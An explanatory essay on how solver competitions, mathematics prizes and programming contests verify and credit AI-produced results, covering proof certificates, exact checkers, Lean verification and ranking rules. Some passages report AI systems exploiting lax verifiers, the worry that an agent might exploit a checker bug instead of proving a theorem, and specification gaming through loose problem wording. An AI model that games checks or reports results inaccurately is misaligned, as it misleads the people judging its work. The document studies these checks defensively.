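A solver can prove in two steps that no assignment of true and false satisfies all four conditions. The first line of its proof is "*a*". The checker tests this line by assuming that *a* is false. Condition 1 then forces *b* to be true and condition 2 forces it to be false, which is a contradiction, so the checker adds "*a*" to the list of conditions. In the second line, the solver claims that the enlarged list is contradictory. With *a* true, condition 3 forces *b* to be true and condition 4 forces it to be false, so the claim holds.

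The checker only followed forced consequences, without searching or guessing, so it can be much simpler than the solver. Real proofs run to millions of lines and allow some stronger kinds of step. Checkers can have bugs too, so SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026) specifies pipelines that use formally verified checkers, meaning that researchers have proved mathematically that the checkers accept only valid proofs.

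SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* sets a limit of 5,000 seconds for each problem in the Main track and counts an unsolved problem as twice that. If proofs weren't required, an entrant could design a solver to guess "unsatisfiable" just before the limit to try to avoid the penalty. SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* disqualifies a solver from every award for a single wrong answer or wrong certificate, and the results page marks it as disqualified. This rule is severe, but chip designers can't use a solver that is sometimes wrong.

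The competition makes exceptions where proofs are impractical. Solvers whose methods can't yet produce certificates enter an Experimental track and win an award only if they outperform top solvers from the Main track. The Parallel track, where a solver runs on many processor cores at once, requires certificates only for satisfiable answers.

Checking proofs slows a solver down. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), an account by a research group in Karlsruhe, describes two versions of the group's solver Mallob. The fast version won the 2026 Parallel track with 300 problems solved, while a version that checks its proofs as it runs did much worse. The slower version also used a different underlying solver, so checking accounts for only part of the difference.

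A related contest covers pseudo-Boolean problems, whose constraints add up weighted yes-or-no choices. It generated more than 5 terabytes of proofs in 2026 (PB Competition, 2026). The contest doesn't always require proofs. For one type of problem, PB Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026) warns that an unsatisfiable answer is "not reliable", because the only check is whether another solver found a solution, so a bug shared by every solver would go unnoticed. In the main tracks, the contest also offers rankings that require certificates of optimality. These work like proofs of unsatisfiability. To show that a cost of 10 is the minimum, a solver proves that no solution costs 9 or less.

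A contest listed on Reservoir, the package index for the proof language Lean, applies the same standard to pure algebra. Entrants must support each answer with either a proof that one law implies another or a finite counterexample. They can run the official judge on their own machines before submitting.

### What a rounding error is worth

Because computers round decimals, most solvers for integer programs accept a solution that violates a constraint by about a millionth. Even a violation that small can matter. Suppose a factory model has a variable that is 1 if a machine is on and 0 if it is off, and limits production to 1,000,000 times that variable. If the solver sets the variable to 0.000001 and treats it as 0, the machine counts as off but can still produce one unit.

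With MIPLIB's 2010 edition, Koch, Gamrath and colleagues therefore supplied a solution checker that uses exact arithmetic, so that the checker adds no rounding errors of its own. Rounding can also make a good solution look bad. In Matrakidis (2020), in *Updated script for miplib2017*|

Many results are marked "fail" or "error" because the library's test script read solutions from a file printed with too few digits.

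The effect of a tolerance is easy to calculate for a problem that many AI systems have attempted. The problem is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles in a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The radii of any two circles must add up to no more than the distance between their centres, and each radius must be no more than the distance from the circle's centre to the nearest side of the square.

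Suppose the checker lets an entrant violate every constraint by *e*. The entrant can add *e*/2 to each radius. No pair is then over its limit by more than *e*, and the total grows by

26 × *e*/2 = 13*e*.

Each wall constraint still has *e*/2 to spare, as if the square had a side of 1 + *e*. The total radius is about 2.6, so stretching the whole arrangement to fill that space adds roughly another 2.6*e*. Altogether, the tolerance adds about 15.6*e* to the total radius.

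| Tolerance *e* | Increase in the total from tolerance alone |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00016 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000016 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.0000016 |

AlphaEvolve's May 2025 packing had a total of about 2.63586, and later AI systems, including Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, reached about 2.63598. A tolerance of a millionth is too small to explain that gain of 0.00012, but a tolerance of a hundred-thousandth could explain all of it. The later systems' totals agree to about six decimal places, so ranking them is meaningful only if everyone uses the same very strict checker.

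An exact checker avoids the problem. It reads the submitted decimals as fractions and compares squares,

(*r*_i + *r*_j)² ≤ (*x*_i − *x*_j)² + (*y*_i − *y*_j)²,

so it never has to round a square root. For 26 circles there are 325 pairs and 104 wall constraints, which a computer can check almost instantly.

Some problems involve roots or other quantities that have no exact decimal form. Interval arithmetic replaces each such number with a lower and an upper bound, and rounds outwards at every step. In a circle packing, if the distance between two centres lies between 0.22360 and 0.22361, the checker accepts the two circles only if their radii add up to at most 0.22360. This can reject a valid packing but never accepts an invalid one.

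An entrant whose packing narrowly fails can usually repair it by subtracting *e*/2 from every radius and shrinking the arrangement slightly. This lowers the score by about 15.6*e*. If the repaired packing still beats the old record, the improvement is real.

### AlphaEvolve's records

Other AlphaEvolve records from 2025 can be checked without a numerical tolerance. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known kissing number from 592 to 593. The certificate is a list of 593 points with whole-number coordinates. If no point is farther from the origin than the smallest distance between any two points, then 593 equal spheres can touch a central one. A program can check this condition for all 175,528 pairs of points using only whole-number arithmetic.

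AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. To check the new scheme, a program multiplies out the 48 products and compares 4,096 coefficients with those of ordinary matrix multiplication. Google published the constructions with code to verify them, so outsiders could check the results without access to AlphaEvolve.

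Establishing that the result was new took more expertise. Methods with only 46 multiplications already existed, but they work only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The main reason to want such a scheme is to apply it repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix, and those methods can't be used that way because the blocks are themselves matrices, for which order does matter. Whether 48 was a record therefore depended on which table it belonged in. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a 48-multiplication scheme that doesn't need complex numbers.

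According to CVRPLib's announcement of a 2026 contest, researchers also beat AlphaEvolve's results in four cases within weeks by using FICO Xpress, a conventional commercial solver. The old records had probably lasted partly because few people had tried modern software on those problems. A new record in a neglected table is a valid result, but it is weak evidence that an AI system searches better than existing tools.

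### Solvers written by AI

A SAT solver is a program rather than a finished answer, so a claim about one depends on where and how someone ran it. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which AI agents rewrote SAT solvers over about 70 rounds. The agents started from five solvers that people had entered in the 2024 competition and used only that year's problems for feedback. On the 2025 problems, the three best evolved solvers solved 347, 345 and 344, while the human-designed winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331.

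The researchers got these figures by running the solvers on their own machines after the contest. In the official results, the same two human-designed solvers solved 327 and 321 problems. The comparison is reasonably fair, because all the solvers ran on the same hardware and the agents had not trained on the 2025 problems. But it is not the same as winning the competition, where entrants must commit to a program before they know the problems or how strong their rivals are.

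A lead of 13 problems could also be partly luck. If the 2025 winner solved 20 problems that the best evolved solver missed, the evolved solver must have solved 33 that the winner missed. Two equally good solvers would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. A lucky lead would be even more likely if the evolved solver was chosen from many versions by their 2025 results.

The proofs also helped during development. SATLUTION automatically discarded four evolved versions that failed the checks on their answers or proofs, and 11 that crashed on some problems. An agent rewarded only for speed would have had an incentive to keep a fast solver that was sometimes wrong.

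The SAT Competition now has separate sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers. These solvers follow the same technical rules as other entries and compete for their own awards, but can't win the regular prizes. The organisers depend largely on entrants to declare what they used. In *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026*, Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues (2026) declared that their code was not AI-tuned and contained no lines by "autonomously acting AIs". That wording allows code that a person wrote with an AI assistant's help, and a proof checker can't detect whether an AI helped.

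A partly AI-designed system won CVRPLib's 30-day vehicle routing contest in January and February 2026. The contest used 100 new instances with 1,000 to 10,000 customers, which the organisers kept secret until the start. The website checked each solution automatically. A team scored for every day it held a record, plus a bonus of five days for each record it held at the end.

The winners, An, Chen and colleagues (2026), report in *A Three-Tier Cooperative Search Framework with LLM-Evolved Components* that they finished with the best known solution on 51 of the 100 instances. Before the contest, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to redesign parts of an existing solver, testing roughly 200 versions of each part for an hour each. *LLM-Driven Automated Algorithm Design for Large-scale VRP* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes another entry in the same contest that also had components a language model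 helped design.

The language model's contribution to the win is hard to determine. Only four of the winning team's 17 search programs used parts the model had designed, and these four took at most 28% of the computing time. Two of them produced the largest improvements in the first two days and none after that. A conventional human-written solver was the most productive program from day 3 to day 12, and another of the four was the most productive from day 19 to day 24. The team reports no run of the whole system without the AI-designed parts, so the result shows that the combination works but not that it needed the language model.

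### What entrants can still dispute

These libraries seem to have had fewer disputes about validity than benchmarks for learned models. Maintainers check a finished solution, so the entrant's code never runs beside the scorer and there is no timer to tamper with. Two people who check the same routes get the same distance, so an improvement of one unit counts without a significance test. The remaining weak point is the checker, as Georgiev and colleagues found when AlphaEvolve exploited verifiers that tested a function at too few points.

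Automatic checking also handles large numbers of claims well. From 4 to 25 November 2026, CVRPLib's log recorded 418 improved solutions, compared with about 60 in all of 2023. Most of the improvements were for a newer set of instances on which early records are easy to beat, so the increase doesn't measure AI progress.

People can still disagree about what counts as better. On 19 November, one contributor replaced a solution for the instance XTW-n895 with a longer one, increasing the total distance from 50,342 to 56,608. This was an improvement because the new solution used 21 vehicles instead of 22, and the table ranks by number of vehicles first. *600 customers*, a table from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, uses the same order but warns that methods for proving optimality usually minimise distance alone and round it differently, so their results are "not directly comparable". An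 agent that collects records from several tables could easily claim a new record by mixing the two conventions.

Public instances also encourage people to build solvers specialised to them. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) presents a system that tailors a solver's rules to specific problems, and *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) tests how well coding agents can write specialised SAT solvers. Specialisation is harmless to a library, since a better route is still an improvement if a narrow program found it, but it matters when somebody cites the record as evidence of a better general solver.

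The SAT Competition reduces this risk by requiring each Main track team to supply 20 problems that no earlier competition has used. But it can be hard to check that a problem is new. The PB Competition's *Benchmarks selection* explains that the competition's test for duplicates finds only identical files, so an old problem with renamed variables or reordered constraints passes as new. An agent could alter many old problems this way, and an entrant could then train on problems that only appear to be unseen.

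Computing power is harder to equalise. The CVRPLib organisers set no limit on it in their contest, arguing that massive parallel search helps an inferior method only up to a point. An and colleagues used up to 42,600 days of processor time, or 426 days per instance. The organisers had spent about 25 days per instance on the starting records, five for each of five methods. The contest required winners to report their computing time, so readers can at least judge how much of a lead could have come from extra computing power.

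The most persistent question is who gets credit, because most new records build on old ones. In December 2023, Keld Helsgaun merged two published solutions for an instance called Flanders2, with lengths of 4,373,245 and 4,373,320, and got one of 4,373,244. The record went under his name, although it was only one unit shorter than the better of the two solutions. In November 2026, Irfan Mahmutogullari improved six records, including Flanders2, by "AI-assisted local re-optimization" of the previous best solutions. CVRPLib discloses this in its log, so readers can see that he started from earlier solutions.

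During its contest, CVRPLib published the length of each solution but hid the routes, so that teams couldn't take a rival's routes and improve them. A permanent library has good reason to publish the routes as well, because then anyone can verify a record and improve on it.

Solver contests have begun to recognise borrowed work more directly. The 2026 rules of SMT-COMP, a competition for solvers that combine logic with arithmetic and other theories, require anyone who enters a solver derived from someone else's to submit its source code (SMT-COMP, 2026). The SAT Competition gave Armin Biere a special award that year because many winning entries were based on his open-source solvers (University of Freiburg, *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals*, 2026).

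## Who decides whether an AI's result wins a prize?

A foundation that has paid a million dollars for a faulty proof can't easily get the money back, whereas a solver library can correct a wrong entry in its table the next day. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the best-known prizes in mathematics, judges very slowly. In 2000 it named seven Millennium Prize Problems and set aside $1 million for each. It has awarded one prize, in 2010, to Grigori Perelman for proving the Poincaré conjecture, and he turned it down. In autumn 2026, AI systems produced proofs for two more of the seven problems.

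### What the Clay rules require

The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts no submissions for its Millennium Prizes. According to its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), whose text dates from 2018, the Institute follows the literature itself, because a plausible solution would be "effectively unmissable". It considers a solution only after it has appeared in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, at least two more years have passed, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. The solution must also answer the question in the official problem description, not a closely related one.

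To judge whether a solution has been accepted, the Institute may count the articles and conferences that discuss it and the awards that honour it. If the Institute then thinks the solution deserves a detailed look, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field. The Institute's decision is final, it gives the solver no explanation, and it normally keeps the deliberations private for fifty years. TASVideos requires the volunteers who judge its tool-assisted speedruns to be more open.

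A prize can go to one or more solvers or their heirs. The Institute gives special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on someone's previously published insights, and it may include that person in the award. If it can't settle whether a proof is correct or who deserves the credit, it may pay nobody. Anyone may win except the Institute's current board members and scientific advisers, and people whom US tax law treats as insiders of the foundation.

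AI does not appear in the rules, and nothing in them requires a winner to have worked without it. Claude, Anthropic's AI system, is not a person on any ordinary reading, so it can't receive the money. It is less clear whether Anthropic could, because US tax law also uses "person" for companies, but the mention of heirs suggests that the drafters meant human beings.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the two-year clock

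The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the remaining zeros have a real part of ½. If true, this would tightly limit how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from the usual estimate.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that he posted the proof on his own website in a formal programming language, not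 as a research paper.

The proof has not appeared in a refereed publication, so the two-year wait required by the prize rules has not begun. If a journal publishes it at the end of 2027, the Institute can't consider it before the end of 2029.

The Institute could shorten this wait, because it may relax its conditions on the publication, including the one about refereeing, if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. It was flexible with Perelman, who posted his papers online and never sent them to a journal, though an earlier version of the rules applied then. If the Institute treated Alpöge's website as a suitable outlet, the wait would end on 20 November 2028.

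The Institute's refusal to consider supplementary material sent in by a solver could also cause trouble. The drafters were probably thinking of people who post them extra pages. But if a journal prints a readable account of the proof and leaves the 17 million lines of code on a website, the code is arguably supplementary, although it is the only part that a computer has checked. Other people's reports on the code would still count as evidence of acceptance.

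The Clay Mathematics Institute has said little about the prize itself. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, it called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and predicted that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. It acknowledged that the rules date from a time when formal verification was much less developed, but said that their principles, which concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", remain valid.

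The 2018 text requires general acceptance and two years of rigorous examination, but it doesn't require that anybody understand the proof. This omission hardly mattered in the past, because mathematicians accepted a proof by understanding it or by trusting colleagues who did. They can now accept one because several programs have checked it. The Institute has sole discretion over what its rules mean, so it may interpret them as requiring understanding. If it does, it should announce this soon and explain how it will judge whether a proof is understood, because people will spend the next two years working toward whatever it asks for.

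Some of that work began within hours. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an independent reading project, breaks the proof into 14 components. It describes the argument as one hard estimate about sums over primes, followed by two well-understood steps from there to the hypothesis. Two checking programs had confirmed, in isolation, that an estimate of this kind implies the Riemann hypothesis. A specialist who wants to understand the proof can therefore start with the estimate.

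### What a computer check establishes

Alpöge wrote his proof in Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step of an argument. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), every Lean proof has to pass a check by a small component called the kernel. A reader can therefore ignore how the author or the AI arrived at the proof.

People can still draw the wrong conclusion from a successful check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, lists four questions to ask about a proof, particularly one that an AI wrote. The Riemann proof provided a good test of these questions eight days later. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of definitions and theorems, certified that the proof satisfied all four criteria.

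Judges first need to check whether the formal statement matches the real problem. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right to a casual reader: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when *a* = *b* = *c* = 0.

A mistake that makes a formal statement too easy to prove is worse than one that makes it false, which is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. If a theorem applied only to numbers with *n* ≥ 3 and *n* < 3, it would be true simply because no such numbers exist, and Lean would accept a proof a few words long.

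Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis fits on one line. For every complex number *s*, if

ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ −2(*n* + 1) for every natural number *n*, and *s* ≠ 1,

then the real part of *s* is ½. The second condition removes the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The third is there because the zeta function has no finite value at 1, while Lean insists that every function return something for every input. Mathlib supplies an arbitrary value at that point, and the condition keeps it out of the theorem. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted this definition long before Alpöge used it.

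Next, the code has to compile, meaning Lean can process all of it without errors. This takes a large computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also kept the code in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, and all got the same exported file.

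The third question is whether the code proves the statement that everybody has vetted. Suppose one of the proof's 175,187 files redefined the zeta function as the constant 1. The function would then have no zeros, and a theorem named "Riemann hypothesis" would follow immediately. To rule this out, the community wrote a short file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's code and found they were the same.

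The last question is whether the proof itself is valid. Lean lets an author assume a statement without proof by declaring it an axiom, so an author could assume the Riemann hypothesis itself. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) at MIT listed every axiom behind the main theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones. These let a proof treat logically equivalent statements as equal, pick an element from any nonempty collection, and treat equivalent objects as a single object, all of which are routine in ordinary mathematics.

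The kernel could also have a bug. AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and Breitner describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof languages. Some people worried that an agent might look for a bug to exploit because that is less work than finding a proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to.

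Organisers can guard against bugs in a checker by using several checkers written by different people. Two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, are also formally verified, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. The SAT Competition's checkers are formally verified too. All the programs that accepted the proof read an inert export of it, so code hidden in the original files could not interfere with them. A benchmark gets the same protection by scoring entries in a separate process.

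### How long the checks took

Checking a proof can be quick. In Sutherland's log, compilation finished at 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. One independent checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. By 22:05 only the slower checks were still running, including Lean's own kernel, which can use only one thread. The kernel had accepted the proof by the time the communities published their certificate the next day. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks from the published export without compiling anything.

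Two results in the log could have misled a hasty adjudicator. One checker stopped on five of the 175,187 files because it reached its default limit on steps, and it accepted those files when Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron returned no verdict because they don't support one construction the proof uses. A checker that stops without a verdict hasn't found an error, so a contest's software should report such stops separately from errors.

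Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so Claude helped check a proof it had helped write. This would be a serious objection if his were the only report. But he published the logs and the digital fingerprints of his files, other people obtained the same export, and the checkers are ordinary programs that give the same result no matter who runs them.

Until recently, no prize could reasonably require a formal proof. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to 500,000 lines. Anthropic's system wrote its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Organisers can now ask entrants with AI tools for a formal proof without excluding most of them, but a mathematician working alone without such tools may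 still find this a heavy burden.

### The right problem

Even a correct formal proof may answer a different question from the one people meant to ask. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a solution by an internal AI system, with a proof in Lean. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem is whether a smooth flow can break down by reaching infinite speed at some point. The system proved that it can.

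OpenAI's proof needs a very contrived external force on the fluid, while most experts had wanted to know whether a flow can break down without one. But Charles Fefferman's official problem description from 2000 offers several versions, and option C allows a force. Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the mathematician Luis Silvestre considers the Institute's problem solved but the most important question about the equations still open. Nine days after the announcement, three other mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't work without the force.

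By the standards of most contests, this is a permitted trick, even though it looks like specification gaming. The Institute published option C, left it in place for 26 years, and promised to judge solutions against the official description. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had also spent several years using external forces to make flows break down, so OpenAI's system did not invent the approach. Córdoba defends the force as realistic because every known fluid is subject to one. If organisers regret the wording of a problem, they should change it for later entrants.

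For most of its problems, the Institute can pay a small sum from other funds and keep the million-dollar prize open if a counterexample shows only that the problem needs rewording. The rules list no such option for Navier–Stokes, where a solution in either direction goes through the standard procedure.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's first reaction was cautious. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and the evaluation as "deliberately unhurried". The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said it won't claim the money. Nobody can claim a Millennium Prize, so this amounts to declining it in advance.

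It also doesn't settle who else might deserve a prize. OpenAI's proof completed the programme of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, with the help of several AI models, had used the same programme to obtain a breakdown for a frictionless fluid, and they announced it the day before OpenAI's result. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on drafts the pair had typed into OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had seen none of that work before its release, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. The Clay rules allow the Institute to include people who did earlier work in an award. The Institute can look up what Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa published, but it has no way to inspect a model's training data.

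### Old solutions to open problems

Lean can't be used to check whether a result is new, as the Erdős problems have shown several times. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand open questions and offered cash for some of them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that this was a serious misrepresentation. On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Finding them was useful, since some were obscure, but Weil had presented the results of a literature search as discoveries by GPT-5. He deleted the post.

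A case from the same month is more instructive because everyone involved behaved well. Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon disproved a conjecture for which Erdős had offered $1,000. It concerned sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same difference, and their counterexample was the set 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13. ChatGPT wrote a formal proof, and Lean accepted it. Alexeev and Mixon then discovered that Marshall Hall had published a counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős offered the money. The formal proof was correct, but checking it did not show that the conjecture had already been disproved.

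Problem 124 on the list combined both kinds of mistake. In late 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a version of it in Lean within hours. Erdős had left out a condition in some of the papers where he stated the problem, and without that condition the answer follows from a known theorem. The version with the condition was much harder, and Aristotle had not solved it.

People and AI systems have also jointly developed proofs of previously open Erdős problems, which Lean's news page lists for January 2026.

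The site now has a companion list, started by Terence Tao, that records what AI contributed to each problem. It separates solutions with no known predecessor from those for which somebody later found one, and it lists literature searches and formalisations separately. The list includes a caution that an absence of earlier work may only mean that nobody has looked very hard, since many of these problems have received little attention.

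This is a good model for any contest that rewards new results. An adjudicator can show that a solution is old by finding one earlier paper, but can't prove that it is new, because any search might miss one. The accurate entry is therefore "no earlier solution known", with a date and a note of who searched and how. An organiser who pays a prize on that basis should decide beforehand what happens if an earlier solution is found. The Clay rules deal with this mainly by requiring a two-year wait, which gives interested people a long time to find any forgotten paper.

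### ARC Prize and its two scoreboards

ARC Prize keeps its questions secret, so old solutions aren't a concern. François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the prize around ARC-AGI, the coloured-grid puzzles also used for the tasks in NeuroGolf. In the 2025 contest, programs had to solve new puzzles from the harder second edition, ARC-AGI-2. The first team to solve 85% of the hidden set would win a grand prize of $700,000.

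Entrants submitted their programs through Kaggle, which ran them offline for up to 12 hours on four modest graphics chips, about $50 worth of computing. To receive a prize, a team had to publish its code under a licence that lets others reuse it. These conditions excluded the leading commercial models, whose owners run them on their own servers and don't release them.

ARC Prize tests those models itself and reports the results on a separate leaderboard. It tests them on a different set of hidden tasks, which it calls semi-private because the questions have to pass through the companies' servers. It publishes the cost per task beside each verified score.

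Results on the two scoreboards differ widely. In 2025 the winning team, NVARC, solved about 24% of the final tasks at roughly 20 cents each, and no one won the grand prize. In February 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, at more than $10 per task. That score was within half a point of the grand prize threshold, but the model was not eligible for any prize money.

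That is less unfair than it sounds, because the contest pays for open methods that anyone can run cheaply, and a company's private model doesn't further that goal, however well it scores. A single ranking would have misled readers in the same way the MLE-bench table did by mixing small and large machines. But if ARC Prize had published only the contest results, readers would have badly underestimated what AI could do. For 2026 it added a third edition, ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the rules of small interactive games without instructions.

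An entry can pass a fixed threshold on a hidden test partly by luck. The hidden set has 120 tasks, so the grand prize required about 102 correct answers. An entry that solves such tasks 82% of the time would get 98 right on average, but would reach 102 or more in about 23% of draws. Testing anyone who crosses the threshold on a second hidden set would reduce this risk and cost little compared with the $700,000 at stake.

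### Rules for formulas that fit

The Ramanujan Machine, a project at the Technion in Israel, uses computers to look for new formulas for constants such as π and *e*. Its programs calculate a candidate formula to many digits and compare the result with the constant. The project's 2026 challenge is an early example of a competition whose rules were written with AI entrants in mind. The rules set conditions on derivations, code and the tools entrants may use.

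A derivation matters here because matching digits are weak evidence after a large search. If an agent tests a trillion unrelated formulas against a constant and compares ten digits, it should expect about 100 matches by chance. Comparing fifty digits makes a chance match practically impossible, but a formula can also come very close to a constant for a mathematical reason without equaling it. For example, *e* raised to the power π√163 differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth.

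The code lets an adjudicator repeat the calculation and see how many candidates the agent tried. A rule on tools is the hardest of the three to enforce, because a finished formula doesn't show which software found it. But such a rule establishes, before anyone starts, which kinds of help count as fair.

### Three kinds of judge

| Judge | Time | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine check of a formal proof | Minutes to about a day | A large rented computer for some hours | Accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement or of an old result |
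| Hidden test | Up to 12 hours at ARC Prize | About $50 of computing per run, plus writing the tasks | Passes a lucky entry near the threshold, or one that has seen leaked tasks |
| Expert panel | Months to years | A great deal of scarce specialists' time | Misses a mistake in a long argument, or can't reach a verdict |

An expert panel can fail to settle whether a proof is correct, as happened with the Kepler conjecture. Hales submitted his original proof, which relied on extensive computer calculations, to a leading journal in 1998. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check all of it. Hales began the formal proof to remove the remaining doubt.

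Panels are much better at short questions. With the Riemann hypothesis, people had to confirm that one line of Lean expresses what Riemann meant, and programs checked the other 17 million lines. A prize committee should divide its work the same way, reserving its experts to judge what the statement means, search for earlier work and decide who gets credit.

Even this reduced job becomes large when AI systems produce results in bulk. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and a committee of three for each would need 2,166 assignments. It supplied Lean code for 290 of the theorems, but Xena found that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to settle a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked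 in Lean" beside the paper could easily have assumed that it did. Somebody still has to compare the remaining 250 or so formal statements with the papers, and the roughly 432 papers without Lean code still need a human referee.

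## Should AI agents share a ranking with people, and who gets the credit?

The organiser of a contest that accepts AI entries can list people and AI systems in one open table, in separate tables, or in a shared table with a label beside each entry.

ISUCON, a Japanese contest in which teams have eight hours to speed up a slow web service, puts all teams in one ranking, whether or not they use AI. One of its problem-setters, whywaita (2026), explains in *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* that the organisers considered banning AI but decided against it. They could not have fully enforced a ban, and they felt that in ISUCON anything should go and the fastest team should win. That is a good argument wherever the result matters more than who produced it. A shared ranking also gives teams no reason to hide their use of AI.

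The organisers worried that the contest would come down to how much each team spent on coding agents. People practising on old problems had reported that agents quickly beat the original winning scores. For 2026 the organisers therefore wrote a problem that an agent could not solve by reading the code. The service ran in three world regions, with a 100-millisecond delay on traffic between them, so teams had to work out which data to keep in each region. Agents also created work for the organisers. Some of the 118 questions they received during the contest read as if an agent had written and sent them, and one team sent three in about eight minutes.

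LakeCTF, a computer security contest, takes the opposite position and bans all generative AI, including autocomplete. According to LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy*, the best way to win such contests had become tuning an agent instead of learning the subject. Beginners lose the will to learn when their peers let ChatGPT solve a challenge in one go, and challenge writers lose interest too. This argument would hold even if every team could afford the same agent, because a contest without beginners or challenge writers will not last. But the ban, like the Ramanujan Machine's rule on tools, is hard to enforce.

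AtCoder's *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs* (2026) proposes dividing the programming site's longer contests into "human only" and "with AI" divisions. Both divisions would work on the same problem and appear on one standings page, with a marker for the division and separate ratings. People who enjoy doing the reasoning themselves could compete with each other, and people who always program with AI could still take part. Readers could also compare the two groups directly, which separate problems would not allow. The labels work much like speedrunning categories, but they depend on honest declarations, and the separate human rating gives people an incentive to lie about using AI.

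AtCoder would not admit autonomous agents to either division. It wants the "with AI" division to remain a contest between people, so it would ban dedicated systems that generate, run and improve solutions by themselves.

### How AtCoder's rules changed

The proposal concerns AtCoder's heuristic contests, in which entrants write programs for optimisation problems where finding a perfect solution is impractical. In June 2025, AtCoder (2025) allowed entrants to ask AI for ideas and code, but not to generate many candidate programs automatically and pick the best. It feared that this would make contests "pay-to-win", especially short ones, where people have little time for trial and error.

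A month later, twelve leading programmers met in Tokyo for the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals. OpenAI sponsored the event and entered a model in an exhibition match against them. The model led for most of the ten hours but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, with about 1.65 trillion points to his 1.81 trillion. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reports that both sides had identical hardware, which presumably refers to the machines that ran the submitted programs, since a model of that size needs a data centre.

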